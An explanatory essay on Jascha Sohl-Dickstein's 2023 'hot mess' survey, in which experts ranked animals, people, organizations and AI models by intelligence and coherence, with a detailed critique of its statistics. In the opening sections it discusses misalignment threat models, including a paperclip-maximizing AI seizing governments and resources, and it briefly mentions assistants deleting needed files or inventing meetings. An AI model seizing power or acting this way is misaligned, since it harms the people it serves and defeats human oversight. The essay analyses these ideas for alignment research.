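# Surveys in which experts rate the intelligence and coherence of animals, people, organizations and AI

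## Why ask whether smarter things are more coherent?

The hot mess hypothesis is the claim that the more intelligent an agent is, the less coherent its behaviour tends to be. Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, a machine-learning researcher, proposed it in a March 2023 blog post, *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, along with a small survey to test it. One group of scientists ranked sixty animals, plants, people, organizations and machine-learning models by intelligence, and another group ranked them by coherence. Those near the top for intelligence tended to rank low for coherence. He read this as evidence against the well-known fear that an AI far cleverer than people would single-mindedly pursue a goal nobody meant it to have.

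Sohl-Dickstein was then a senior staff research scientist in Google's Brain group. A biography from ICLR, a machine-learning conference, credits him with inventing diffusion models, the technique behind many image generators. He has since moved to Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and co-wrote a sequel there, *The Hot Mess of AI*, with Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026). His 2012 doctorate in computational neuroscience helps explain why he ran a survey. He remembers the field as full of clever theories that contradicted one another, and recordings from a handful of neurons could not rule any of them out. He thinks writing about AI risk is in a similar state, so he looked for a testable step in the usual argument.

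### The argument and its hidden step

Sohl-Dickstein sketches the argument like this:

1. Researchers keep improving AI models until some are as intelligent as the smartest humans.
2. Further improvement, by people or by the models themselves, produces superintelligence: machines much more intelligent than any human or human institution.
3. A superintelligent machine is extremely effective at achieving whatever goal its makers programmed or trained into it.
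4. If that goal differs even slightly from human values, the outcome is disastrous.

The jump from "slightly" to "disastrous" needs explaining. The stock example is an AI whose owner, a paperclip company, tells it to maximize paperclip production. If the AI is powerful enough and follows the instruction inflexibly enough, its best plan involves overthrowing governments and covering the Earth with paperclip factories. The instruction doesn't mention governments, but control over people and resources helps with almost any goal. Writers on AI risk call such widely useful aims instrumental goals. Katja Grace (2022) gives a milder example in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* ("x-risk" is short for existential risk, a threat to humanity's survival or its whole future). One person wants everything to be red and another wants everything to be a cube. Their wishes are compatible, since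 everything could be a red cube, but the two are still rivals if both projects might run short of energy.

Misalignment, in this literature, is a gap between what an AI system aims at or does and what people want from it. The four steps describe one kind of misalignment, and their argument holds only if the machine pursues the same goal on every occasion and directs all its abilities toward it. Steps 1 and 2 concern only ability, so this assumption first appears in step 3, in the phrase "whatever goal".

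Economists describe such single-mindedness precisely with a utility function, a rule that gives every possible outcome a number, higher for better. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro explained its use to AI researchers in a talk posted on his site as Self-Aware Systems' *AGI 08 talk the basic AI drives* (2009). A program that only plays chess doesn't need a utility function, but one that should play both chess and checkers has to decide, each time it acts, which game to play and how much each matters relative to the other. A utility function settles all such trade-offs in advance. When outcomes are uncertain, the agent multiplies each outcome's number by its probability. The expected utility of an action *a* is the sum, over all outcomes *o*, of P(*o* given *a*) × u(*o*), and a perfectly coherent agent always takes the action with the highest expected utility.

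Coherence is how closely an entity's behaviour resembles the pursuit of one fixed utility function or, more loosely, of one self-consistent set of goals. Intelligence here means capability, or what an entity could work out or bring about, regardless of how well it uses that ability. If Sohl-Dickstein had defined intelligence as success in reaching one's goals, self-defeating behaviour would have lowered an entity's intelligence by definition, leaving little to test. Step 3 requires what he calls supercoherence, which is behaviour much more coherent than that of any human or human institution.

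An incoherent AI could still be misaligned. Sohl-Dickstein distinguishes an AI that steadily pursues the wrong goal, such as the paperclip maximizer, from an AI whose actions don't serve any consistent goal. An assistant of the second kind might delete a needed file in one session, invent a meeting in the next and make neither mistake in a third. He expects existential danger only from steady pursuit of a wrong goal, and compares the harm from inconsistency to industrial accidents and misinformation.

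He drew intelligence and coherence as the two axes of a square, with an example machine in each corner. A thermostat is in the corner for low intelligence and high coherence, since it does very little and everything it does helps hold one temperature. He wrote that most work on misalignment places any superintelligent AI in the corner where both are high. He suspected that AI systems would instead become less coherent as they became more intelligent.

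Grace also uses a thermostat, as the start of a spectrum. Next comes a thermostat that also controls the windows, and near the far end is a system that keeps the room at 68 degrees by upgrading the house, buying research and building a mining empire. The plain thermostat and this last system are near opposite ends of her spectrum, but in Sohl-Dickstein's square they are equally coherent and differ only in intelligence. Only the last system is frightening, but both can look perfectly consistent from outside, since the thermostat reacts in a fixed way and the other system seeks out new routes to a fixed result.

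### What he suspected before collecting data

His main example was people. Humans seem to be the most intelligent creatures on the planet, yet they pursue goals that conflict and change over time, and they regularly sabotage themselves. It also didn't seem clear to him that smarter people behave more consistently. He offered this as an impression. It also compares humans with an ideal, while the hypothesis requires comparing them with less intelligent animals.

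He had also watched language models misbehave. When the models of early 2023 did something unexpected, he wrote, they were doing something ill-conceived and were almost never following some other clear goal in place of their instructions. A small change in the prompt's wording, the sampling method or the random seed could change what they did. Three years later, Hägele and colleagues still described AI failures as often random-looking and serving no coherent goal.

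Sohl-Dickstein argued in a footnote that training a machine-learning model to optimize a mathematical objective need not make it coherent. After training, people use the model in settings where that objective no longer applies: a language model learns to predict text, but hardly anyone uses it for that. In reinforcement learning, where a model learns from rewards for its actions, there is usually no fixed objective even during training. The model learns partly from records of what its earlier versions did, and often alongside a second model, a "critic" that estimates how good its actions are. Each model changes as the other does, and the overall process need not optimize any single function.

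His most general reason was complexity. Requiring everything a system does to serve one well-defined goal is an extremely strong constraint, and he expected it to become harder to satisfy as systems became more intelligent and therefore more complex. This is surely right as a claim about the number of possible behaviours, but that number is a poor guide to which behaviours will occur. Far more sequences of chess moves lose than win, yet chess programs still win because their developers selected for the rare winning sequences. The complexity argument is persuasive only if nothing selects for coherence with similar force.

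He also put the hypothesis in statistical terms, which became important for the 2026 paper. Over many attempts, an AI's actions may differ from those that would be best by human values. The average difference is *bias*, and the scatter between attempts is *variance*. A rifle with a bent sight shows bias if it misses to the left every time, while an unsteady hand adds variance by scattering the shots. The usual story about misaligned superintelligence predicts that its errors will be mostly bias, while the hot mess hypothesis predicts that they will be mostly variance.

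### Was coherence assumed, or argued for?

Sohl-Dickstein wrote that many popular fears about superintelligent AI rest on an unstated assumption of supercoherence, and that most work on misalignment risk takes it for granted. Jakub, a contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum, doubted in *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment* (2023) that most alignment researchers would recognize their research in this description, and added that the four-step story is only one of several accounts of how AI could go wrong.

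One of Sohl-Dickstein's own sources supports the objectors. He cites Grace on the role of coherence in arguments about AI risk, and her post opens with the premise that superhuman AI systems are likely to be "goal-directed". She gives three reasons. Goal-directed systems are commercially valuable because a customer can give them an objective and let them work out the strategy. Training may produce such systems even when nobody intends it. And "coherence arguments" may imply that a system with some goal-direction will acquire more.

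One well-known coherence argument is Arbital's *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent*, which *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (Richard Ngo, 2019) attributes to Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI risk. It starts with a traveller who prefers San Francisco to Berkeley, San Jose to San Francisco, and Berkeley to San Jose. No utility function fits these preferences, because Berkeley would need a higher utility than itself. If the traveller starts in Berkeley and will pay $50 for a taxi to each preferred city, the traveller spends $150 and ends up back in Berkeley.

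Less obvious inconsistencies cost money too. Most people prefer a certain $1 million to a 90% chance of $5 million, but also prefer a 9% chance of $5 million to a 10% chance of $1 million. If getting nothing has zero utility, the first preference means that u($1m) > 0.9 × u($5m). The second means that 0.09 × u($5m) > 0.1 × u($1m), or equivalently 0.9 × u($5m) > u($1m), which contradicts the first. Economists call this the Allais paradox. Yudkowsky describes a game with a switch and two dice in which someone with both preferences pays a penny to swap one gamble for the other and then, if the first die lands a certain way, pays another penny to swap back.

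The agent may notice such losses and change its own habits, its programmers may notice them and repair it, or training may reward versions that waste less. Each of these requires detecting wasted money, but not a theory of rationality. Omohundro had made much the same point about machines that can redesign themselves, and his *Rational agents have universal drives* (Self-Aware Systems, 2013) treats every irrationality in a system as an opportunity for self-improvement. Yudkowsky's conclusion is more cautious than the word "supercoherence" suggests, because perfect coherence would take too much computation for any real agent. He expects only that humans won't be able to predict any large inconsistency in a highly optimized agent, since the agent can find and remove any that people can easily find. He also lists ways the argument could fail and advises against basing a safety plan on it.

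Rohin Shah, another AI-safety researcher, objected that any behaviour maximizes some utility function. For example, a creature that twitches on the ground perfectly maximizes a function that assigns 1 to exactly the twitches it makes and 0 to everything else, yet it is harmless. If every behaviour is coherent in this sense, we can't infer anything about what an AI will do from knowing that it will be coherent. Ngo thought Shah was broadly correct, but found the matter more complicated than Shah had made it.

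Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, replied that a creature's coherence depends on the preferences it really has, not on whether an observer can invent a utility function that makes it look coherent. Her example is a software assistant that buys its owner a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to one with morning classes for $7, and then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The owner now pays $6 for something no better than the $5 membership. An agent could want exactly this sequence of purchases, but if the assistant simply prefers more gym and more money, and weighs them differently from one offer to the next, it has a reason to change, and its makers have a reason to change it. This seems right, and it answers Shah's objection at its strongest point. It also makes coherence harder to judge from outside, because an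 observer can't tell from behaviour alone which preferences a creature has.

Grace does not think the pressure she describes guarantees anything. Humans have had hundreds of thousands of years to become coherent and still fall for the Allais paradox. Self-repair can also fail. Her 2022 post imagines an agent that ranks apples above bananas, bananas equal to oranges, oranges above pears, and pears above apples. It notices something odd about oranges and pears and lowers oranges to the level of pears. Its preferences are still circular, because it still ranks bananas above pears, pears above apples, and apples above bananas. She also describes a house-tidying robot made entirely of if-then reflexes, which could be useful and reliable with nothing in it to push it toward greater coherence. Buyers might even prefer such a robot if full-blown maximizers are as hard to control as the risk argument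 implies.

It is unfair to say the field merely assumed coherence, because people had spent years arguing about it. The charge is fairer as a complaint about evidence, since both sides had offered examples and theorems instead of measurements. Grace wrote that how quickly a given system would become more coherent, and how much goal-direction it takes to cause a disaster, are empirical questions. A ranking of existing animals, people, organizations and models bears on those questions only indirectly, because Yudkowsky's argument concerns what strong optimization does to a system over time. But it might show whether coherence has so far tended to accompany intelligence.

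## How was the 2023 survey run, and what did it find?

Sohl-Dickstein ran the survey by email and chat among scientists he knew. He conceded that "intelligent" and "coherent" have no accepted, measurable definitions and that people use both words loosely. He went ahead because writers on AI risk use the same loose language when they reason from intelligence to coherence in arguments about superintelligence. It is therefore fair to ask how people who study brains and machine-learning models apply those words to things that already exist. However, the survey collected opinions about the entities and did not measure their behavior.

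### The people and the lists

Four people listed a total of sixty entities for the survey. One listed well-known machine-learning models of diverse capability, another diverse non-human organisms, a third well-known humans of diverse intelligence, and a fourth diverse human institutions such as corporations, governments and non-profits. They were asked for models that varied in capability and humans who varied in intelligence, but not for entities that varied in coherence, so the lists may cover a wider range of intelligence than of coherence.

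Five raters then sorted all sixty entities by intelligence, and six others sorted them by coherence. The survey had fifteen roles in all but only fourteen participants, because one of the intelligence raters had also written the list of organisms. The post's acknowledgements list thirteen volunteers by name and one anonymously. Hägele and colleagues described the same survey in an appendix to their 2026 paper but reported 15 subjects, apparently counting roles. The overlap looks harmless because the person who filled two roles never rated coherence, though they may already have had a ranking of the animals' intelligence in mind when they picked them.

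All the raters had a PhD or were working towards one, and all had done research in neuroscience, machine learning or, most commonly, both. Sohl-Dickstein hoped that this background made them unusually good judges of biological and artificial intelligence, and that the volunteers would be careful because they knew him personally. Hägele and colleagues later called them "experts", which is accurate for the models and perhaps for the animals, but less obviously for the institutions, since training in neuroscience doesn't cover how institutions make decisions. Sohl-Dickstein called the study a pilot and its results suggestive, because it pooled the subjective judgments of a few people with similar backgrounds.

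He labelled most entities in his plots but kept the people anonymous. He had promised the raters this so that they would rank honestly, and he also thought it classier not to rank people in public. He named only one of the people, Elon Musk, and didn't say which point was his. Readers who discussed the plots mention an ant, a sloth and an oak tree among the organisms, and the US Congress among the institutions. The models they mention include GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020; AlphaGo, which beat the world's best players at the board game Go; ResNet-18, a small network that recognizes objects in pictures; and a linear classifier, about the simplest program that can sort images. All the models date from March 2023 or earlier, so none is close to today's AI systems.

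The person who compiled the list of humans felt uncomfortable naming people whom others regard as unusually stupid, so the list covers only people of about median intelligence and above, at least by reputation. It also includes some fictional characters. Before anyone had sorted the list, Sohl-Dickstein told its compiler that he would analyse these characters separately, because the traits of invented people might go together in ways that the traits of real people do not. For example, many novelists have given a genius one fixed purpose in life.

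Sohl-Dickstein had feared that the ratings of fictional characters would show a clear but unrealistic pattern, but they were inconsistent. Some raters placed the characters among the real humans, some gave them the lowest possible intelligence, and some grouped them with the organizations. A rater placing Sherlock Holmes, for example, might be thinking of a brilliant detective or of words on a page. Sohl-Dickstein left the fictional characters out of his results, and he does not say whether the count of sixty includes them.

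### What the raters read

The intelligence raters read the question "How intelligent is this entity?" with a note explaining that it concerned capability and was "explicitly not about competence", and that they should try to ignore how effectively the entity uses its intelligence. This is easier to do for people, since clever people who use their intelligence poorly are a familiar sight, than for an ant or a linear classifier, where there is hardly any difference between what it could do and what it does.

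The coherence raters read a single question in three phrasings, which Sohl-Dickstein offered in the hope of reducing ambiguity:

- How well can the entity's behaviour "be explained as trying to optimize a single fixed utility function"?
- How well does "a coherent and self-consistent set of goals" match what the entity does?
- "To what degree is the entity not a hot mess of self-undermining behavior?"

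He added that raters should judge a machine-learning model by its behaviour on "downstream tasks", the jobs people give it after training. Without this instruction, raters could reasonably have called nearly every model coherent, because developers train each one to minimize a single mathematical function.

The three phrasings can reduce ambiguity only if they all describe the same property. A rater unsure what it would mean for a sloth to optimize a utility function could use the "hot mess" phrasing instead, while a rater who liked thinking in economic terms could use the first.

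Sohl-Dickstein published the anonymized rankings in a spreadsheet, along with his analysis notebook, and invited anyone to reuse both. One reader noticed that the second group's tab was labelled with the word "alignment" instead of "coherence", and wondered about the study's original purpose. The label may simply come from the second phrasing, whose original wording asks how well "aligned" the behaviour is with a set of goals.

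### Precautions against bias

Sohl-Dickstein was concerned that his own or his subjects' beliefs about AI risk might influence the results. He therefore did not tell the subjects his hypothesis, and he had subjects supply the entities so that he could not choose examples that favored it. The first precaution may not have fully worked, since friends and colleagues may have heard his opinions in the months before he emailed them a list.

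He put the entities in a new random order for each rater. People who sort sixty items by hand are likely to leave some of them near where they started, so a shared starting order would have made the raters appear to agree more than they did.

Finally, each rater saw only one of the two attributes, which was probably the most valuable precaution. If the same people had sorted the list for both attributes, a rater who disliked a certain company might have marked it down both times, and a rater who had just put a dog above a beetle for intelligence might have felt obliged to say something different about coherence. Either habit can produce a correlation that has nothing to do with the entities. With separate groups, one person's quirks cannot affect both scores, though beliefs common to the two groups still can. A coherence rater could also still have thought about how clever each entity was.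 Sohl-Dickstein credits Asako Miyakawa, who worked through the design with him, with everything in it that is well controlled, and takes responsibility for the rest.

### From sorted lists to points on a plot

Each rater ranked all sixty entities in order. One such ranking settles 1,770 pairwise comparisons (60 × 59 ÷ 2), such as whether an ant is more coherent than the US Congress. Sohl-Dickstein averaged the five intelligence raters' ranks to get each entity's judged intelligence, and the six coherence raters' ranks to get its judged coherence. Each entity is one point on a plot of judged intelligence against judged coherence.

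He also computed a standard error for each average and drew it as an error bar. The standard error estimates how much the average would typically vary if one repeated the exercise with other raters of the same kind. An invented example shows the arithmetic. Four raters sort three entities by coherence, and 3 means most coherent:

| | Rater A | Rater B | Rater C | Rater D | Average rank | Standard error |
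|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moss | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 2.5 | 0.50 |
| Dog | 2 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2.0 | 0.41 |
| City council | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1.5 | 0.29 |

The moss has an average rank of 2.5. Three raters differ from that average by 0.5 and one by 1.5, so the squared differences add up to 3. Dividing by one less than the number of raters gives 1, and the square root of that, the standard deviation, is also 1. The standard error is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of raters, or 1 ÷ √4 = 0.5. An error bar of one standard error therefore runs from 2.0 to 3.0 for the moss and from about 1.6 to 2.4 for the dog. The bars overlap, and these four raters' rankings do not settle which of the two is more coherent.

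The plots show average ranks, which record order but not distance. A rater who thinks the moss is vastly more coherent than the dog therefore affects the averages as much as one who thinks it is slightly more coherent. Ranks also depend on what else is on the list, as Sohl-Dickstein acknowledges. If the list of organisms had included ten more beetles, everything the raters consider cleverer than a beetle would have risen ten places. An average near the middle of the scale can mean that every rater put the entity there or that half put it at the top and half at the bottom, and readers can tell which only from the error bar.

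### The trend within each category

Sohl-Dickstein first plotted living creatures, human organizations and machine-learning models separately. In each category, the entities that one group of raters judged more intelligent tended to be the ones the other group judged less coherent.

The post shows these results as scatter plots with error bars and reports no correlation coefficient, so readers have to judge the strength of each trend by eye. In *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, Jakub described the correlation as strong for living creatures, moderate for institutions and strong for models. He also named the US Congress as one of the least coherent organizations, and humans as among the least coherent creatures.

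That last detail matters because the plot of living creatures combines people with animals and plants. If people are grouped at the end of the plot where intelligence is high and coherence is low, they contribute a good deal to the downward trend even if intelligence and coherence are unrelated among them. The plot doesn't show whether the more intelligent people on the list also received lower coherence ranks than the others. Sohl-Dickstein had doubted before the survey that smarter people behave more consistently, so a separate plot of the humans would be useful, but neither he nor Hägele and colleagues made one. One reader who considered only the humans thought they gave the hypothesis little support. The sample is poorly suited to the question because it leaves out the lower half of human intelligence.

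For each of the three plots, Sohl-Dickstein re-ranked each rater's entities within their own category. If a rater put the only three organisms at places 5, 6 and 50 in the full list, their new ranks would be 1, 2 and 3, and the large gap between the last two would disappear.

Re-ranking can even reverse the order of two animals. Suppose two raters put an octopus at 20 for intelligence and a pigeon at 21, where higher numbers mean more intelligent, while a third rater puts the octopus at 50 and the pigeon at 22. On the full list, the octopus is well ahead, with an average of 30 against about 21. If we rank only these two animals, the pigeon comes out ahead, because two of the three raters judged it more intelligent.

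A reader of the post objected to re-ranking entities within each category, because the raters had sorted all sixty together. Re-ranking still seems the better choice for questions about a single category. The distance between the octopus and the pigeon in the full list depends on how many companies and chatbots a rater put between them, which has little to do with either animal. Re-ranking also removes disagreements about how whole categories compare. At least one rater told Sohl-Dickstein that they had put every organization above every individual human for intelligence, since organizations consist of humans and they did not know how else to compare them. Such a decision moves dozens of entities up or down the full list but does not change the order of the organizations. The choice seems to have mattered little in practice, since Sohl-Dickstein reports that re-ranking changed the arrangement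 of the points only slightly.

### All sixty on one plot

Sohl-Dickstein put the categories on one plot, using the ranks from the full list. Each category still had a downward trend, but the trends were offset from one another. He wrote that models were far less coherent than living creatures of the same judged intelligence. He found this striking because humans already seemed horribly incoherent to him, and the raters considered models about as incoherent as humans but far less intelligent.

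This comparison goes against the hypothesis as he stated it. If greater intelligence brings less coherence, models that are much less intelligent than people should be much more coherent, but the raters did not think they were. The survey found three separate trends, each within one category. A single correlation for all sixty entities would probably be weaker than any of them, because a group of models low on both scales pulls the overall trend in the opposite direction.

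The models ranked very low for intelligence. One reader thought the plot implied that every model had a lower average intelligence rank than everything else on the list, including the ant and the oak tree. If so, no creature was "at the same estimated intelligence" as a typical model, and the comparison depends on extending the creatures' trend below the lowest-ranked creature.

The same reader checked the individual rankings and found that only two of the five intelligence raters had put GPT-3 above the oak tree. All five were scientists familiar with machine learning, and the question told them to consider capability. By then, GPT-3 could write passable essays and simple computer programs. Perhaps the other three were thinking of what an organism must do to stay alive for centuries, or perhaps they felt that a language model has no intelligence of its own and put all such things at the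 bottom. Either way, most users of AI would not recognize the scale that places models relative to trees. The plot of models alone avoids this problem, since a rater with odd views about oak trees can still sensibly judge GPT-3 more intelligent than a linear classifier.

Sohl-Dickstein's simplest explanation for the offsets between categories is that raters did not know how to compare such different things and improvised rules, like the one about organizations and humans. He considered comparisons across categories even more fraught than comparisons within them.

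He also considered the possibility that the gaps are real. Evolution might explain why animals seem more coherent than models, because a species can keep an increase in intelligence only if its members use it to survive and reproduce, and the developers of a model are under no such pressure. He added that evolution does not strictly optimize anything. Peacocks have tails, and male fiddler crabs have oversized claws, because these helped individual males compete with other males, even though such traits can leave the species as a whole worse off. One could test whether survival selects for coherence by checking whether institutions that have lasted longer are more coherent than equally intelligent ones that have not.

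Organizations might likewise be smarter than individual people, more coherent, or both, because their internal rules direct many people's efforts towards one purpose. Sohl-Dickstein tentatively concluded from this that it might be better to build frameworks in which many AI models work together than to make individual models more powerful. A gap between two clusters of dots is weak evidence for such a broad conclusion, especially since at least one rater stipulated part of the gap.

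### How far the raters agreed

To see whether the raters had similar opinions, Sohl-Dickstein compared their lists in pairs. He used Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two raters give exactly the same order, -1 if one order is the reverse of the other, and around 0 if the orders are unrelated. When there are no ties, the formula is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² ÷ (n(n² − 1)),

where n is the number of entities and d is the difference between the two ranks that an entity received.

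In the table of invented raters above, A and B give the same order, so every d is 0 and ρ is 1. Raters A and C agree about the moss but swap the dog and the council. Their differences are 0, 1 and -1, so the squares add up to 2 and ρ = 1 − 12/24 = 0.5. Raters C and D have opposite orders, so their ρ is -1. The average ρ over all six pairs is 0, which means that on the whole these raters don't agree. Their average ranks still put the moss first, the dog second and the council third. Averaging always produces some order, so one has to check separately whether the raters agree.

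Sohl-Dickstein plotted the correlation between every pair of raters in the real survey, again without giving a summary figure. The five intelligence raters form ten pairs, and the six coherence raters form fifteen. The raters' lists were fairly similar for intelligence, even when the entities came from different categories, but often differed greatly for coherence. In his heading for the coherence result, he wrote that the judgments "differ wildly".

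The contrast is a little surprising, because the intelligence raters had less detailed instructions. But few people have ever compared the coherence of an animal with that of an organization, while most have some practice ranking animals and acquaintances by intelligence and can fall back on a familiar order, with humans near the top and insects near the bottom.

Sohl-Dickstein thought the downward trends were robust to this disagreement, because the error bars in his plots are small compared with the trends. That is a reasonable argument that the coherence scores aren't just noise. Random disagreement usually blurs a trend, and it would be odd for noise from one group of raters to line up with another group's opinions in all three categories. But he also wrote that the disagreement should make readers suspicious about what the coherence question measures, because raters may have understood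 it differently. Small error bars can't remove that suspicion, since they show how precisely the survey estimated an average, not whether the raters were judging the same thing.

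## How strong is the evidence from eleven raters and sixty entities?

Sohl-Dickstein bases his case for trusting the downward trends on his short error bars, which extend one standard error each way. Because each average comes from only five or six raters, those bars cover less of the possible chance error than a reader may assume.

### What five or six opinions can support

In a large sample, the range from one standard error below the average to one above it has a 68% chance of containing the true average. Motulsky (2014), in *Common misconceptions about data analysis and statistics*, points out that the chance drops to 58% with three measurements. The same calculation gives 63% for five raters and 64% for six. So more than a third of the bars in the survey's plots probably do not contain the average that a very large group of similar raters would give.

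Scientists usually want an interval with a 95% chance of containing the true average. In a large sample, it extends 1.96 standard errors on each side. With five raters it extends about 2.8, and with six about 2.6, so each bar would have to be more than two and a half times as long to show a 95% interval. These multiples are larger than 1.96 because the standard error is itself estimated from the same five or six ratings. If the raters happen to agree closely about an entity, its bar will be too short, and readers can't tell this from the plot.

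Gabbrielli, Valkama and colleagues (2026), in *Guidelines for selecting variability measure in limited-size ANOVA experiments*, simulated thousands of small experiments and found that standard deviations from a handful of measurements varied widely and tended to be too low. For bell-shaped data, a standard deviation calculated from five measurements is off by more than half its true value about 15% of the time, and one from six measurements about 11% of the time. Among sixty entities, about nine of the intelligence bars and six of the coherence bars would be off by that much.

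A single rater can also change an average a lot. Suppose five coherence raters put the sloth at 40, 41, 42, 43 and 44, and a sixth puts it at 6. The first five average 42, but all six average 36, a rank that no rater gave. The standard error is 6.0, so the plotted bar runs from 30 to 42 and the 95% interval from about 20 to 52. A rater who moves an entity from one end of the list to the other shifts a six-rater average by almost ten places, and two such raters shift it by almost twenty.

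The trend across entities should be more reliable than any single entity's score, because errors that differ from one entity to the next partly cancel. But the same six people produced every coherence score, so a rater with an unusual idea of coherence would apply it to every entity and could skew the whole trend. Adding another hundred entities would not help with this, because the scores would still reflect how only six scientists understand "coherent".

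The entities are a small sample too. If the four lists were equally long, each held fifteen names. Suppose the correlation between judged intelligence and judged coherence in one list is -0.6. If those fifteen were a random sample of their kind, the 95% interval for the correlation in the whole population would run from roughly -0.85 to -0.13, or from very strong to very weak. The entities were not chosen at random, so even this interval understates the uncertainty.

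The raters also weren't a random sample of scientists. They had similar training, which is one reason Sohl-Dickstein called the survey a "pilot experiment", and they all knew him. People who share a field and colleagues tend to share opinions, so the raters may agree with one another more than strangers would. The standard error doesn't measure this effect or how zoologists or political scientists would answer, and they might rank an ant or the US Congress quite differently.

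Jakub judged the sample too small in *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment*. Hägele and colleagues included the survey in their 2026 paper but added no raters, so the paper repeats the same eleven people's opinions and doesn't count as a replication.

### What disagreement does to a correlation

The coherence raters often disagreed, and readers of the post treated this as a serious flaw. How serious it is depends on whether the raters' errors were independent.

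The usual measure is reliability, which for a panel of raters is the correlation one would expect between its average ranks and those of another panel of the same size and kind. Charles Spearman, who also devised the rank correlation, and William Brown independently published a formula for it in 1910. If *r* is the average correlation between two raters and *k* is the number of raters, then

reliability = *k* × *r* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*).

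The correlations in this example are invented. Suppose that two coherence raters typically correlate at 0.3. Then 30% of the variation in a rater's list reflects opinions that all the raters share, and the other 70% is that rater's own. Averaging six lists leaves the shared part at 30 but cuts the raters' own part to 70 ÷ 6, or about 11.7. The shared part is now 30 out of 41.7, a reliability of 0.72. The formula gives the same result: 6 × 0.3 ÷ (1 + 5 × 0.3) = 0.72. Six people whose ratings correlate only weakly in pairs can therefore produce a fairly stable average. If the five intelligence raters typically correlate at 0.8, their reliability is 5 × 0.8 ÷ (1 + 4 × 0.8), or about 0.95.

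Spearman had already shown in 1904 what imperfect reliability does to a correlation. In modern notation,

expected correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of one measure × reliability of the other).

In the example, √(0.72 × 0.95) is about 0.83, so the survey correlation would be about 83% as large as the true one. A true correlation of -0.6 would appear as about -0.5. If the coherence raters correlated with each other at only 0.1, their reliability would be 0.4 and the same correlation would shrink to about -0.37. The "true" correlation is between the average opinions of an unlimited number of similar raters, who may still be wrong about the animals.

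Independent noise in the ratings weakens a correlation and can create one only by chance. Chance correlations can occur in short lists, but they are as likely to be positive as negative. If intelligence and coherence ranks were unrelated, a list of fifteen entities would show a correlation of -0.6 or lower about one time in a hundred. The same people rated all three categories, so the survey's three downward trends aren't independent tests, but random error is still a poor explanation for them. If the raters' disagreements were only random, the real trends would be steeper than the plotted ones.

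Errors that run in the same direction across raters are far more dangerous. *Corruption of the Pearson correlation coefficient by measurement error* (Saccenti, Hendriks and Smilde, 2020) gives an example from chemistry. When the signals of two substances overlap, software divides one total between them, so if it assigns too much to one, it assigns too little to the other. Over many samples, the two amounts seem to move in opposite directions even if they are unrelated. The paper's formulas show that correlated errors like these can inflate a correlation, create one where none exists or reverse its sign, and that taking more samples doesn't fix this.

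Something similar could affect the survey even though different people rated intelligence and coherence. Suppose that the two properties are unrelated, but that more intelligent entities behave in more complicated ways and all six coherence raters misread complicated behaviour as incoherence. If both properties have a standard deviation of 1 and the raters take off 0.75 points of coherence for each extra point of intelligence, their scores have a variance of 1 + 0.75², or 1.5625, and a standard deviation of 1.25. The misreading alone would then produce a correlation between intelligence and rated coherence of -0.75 ÷ 1.25, or -0.6.

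Reliability can't detect this kind of error, because the formula counts whatever the raters share as signal. If all six had sorted the list from simple to complicated, the reliability would have been excellent. Good agreement on coherence would therefore not have shown that the raters were judging the right thing. The poor agreement is less damaging than it looks if it came from random disagreement.

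### Which entities reached the lists

One reader of the post raised a different objection, about the choice of organizations. People tend to list notable organizations, and both intelligence and coherence help an organization become notable. Selecting for notability can therefore make the two traits look negatively correlated when they are unrelated. Statisticians call this collider bias.

Imagine 100 companies, of which 25 are clever and focused, 25 clever and muddled, 25 dull and focused, and 25 dull and muddled. Cleverness and focus are unrelated, since half of the clever companies are focused and so are half of the dull ones. Suppose the dull and muddled companies never become well known, and someone lists the other 75. Half of the clever companies on the list are focused, but all of the dull ones are. Anyone studying the list would conclude that clever companies tend to be less focused,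 although that isn't true of the original 100.

The effect can be large. Give every organization in the world a score for intelligence and another for coherence, where the two are independent and follow the same bell curve. Then keep only the organizations whose two scores have a high sum. This squeezes the variation in the sum but leaves the variation in the difference between the scores untouched. If *v* is the fraction of the sum's variance that remains, the correlation among the organizations kept is

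(*v* − 1) ÷ (*v* + 1).

With no selection, *v* is 1 and the correlation is 0. Keeping the top half lowers *v* to 0.363 and produces a correlation of about -0.47. Keeping the top tenth lowers *v* to 0.169 and produces a correlation of about -0.71. Selection can even make a positive correlation negative. If intelligence and coherence had a correlation of +0.3 among all organizations, the top tenth would still show about -0.52.

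These figures are upper limits in one respect, because they assume that notability depends only on the two traits. Organizations also become famous for their size, age, power or scandals. If such factors account for half of the variation in notability, keeping only the most notable tenth produces a correlation of about -0.26 between two independent traits. That still makes a moderate trend in a short list hard to interpret.

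The person who listed the organizations was asked for diverse ones, not famous ones, but people can only list organizations they have heard of, and raters can only rank names they recognize. The objection may also apply to the models, though the reader did not say so. Sohl-Dickstein asked for "well known" models, and researchers may remember a model either because it was impressive or because it did one job dependably. The linear classifier on the list fits this pattern, since it is famous and useful but not at all clever. However, he also asked for models of diverse capability, and someone who deliberately covers the whole range isn't simply picking the most notable models.

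The objection applies much less well to animals and plants, as the same reader recognized. People have heard of ants, sloths and oak trees because they are common, strange or large, not because they pursue their goals with unusual consistency. Yet Jakub called the trend strong for living creatures and only moderate for institutions, the reverse of what one would expect if selection for notability explained the whole result. Selection could plausibly account for much of the trend among institutions, but the trend among creatures needs another explanation. The reader suspected that it came from what the raters meant by "coherence".

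Companies that are both unintelligent and incoherent tend to stay obscure, and many go bankrupt. If those bankruptcies produce the negative correlation between intelligence and coherence, it would appear even in a complete register of surviving companies. But it wouldn't mean that a company becomes less coherent as it becomes more intelligent. The hot mess hypothesis, as an argument about future AI, needs a claim of that kind, because it is about what happens to AI systems as developers make them smarter.

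### The humans

The people on the list should be the survey's most informative entities, because the argument about AI risk concerns machines at or above human intelligence, and comparing an ant with a sloth involves only animals far below that level. The reader who found little support for the hypothesis among the humans thought this fitted a different prediction, that intelligence and coherence are not strongly related at low levels and that the pattern changes near the top of the human range.

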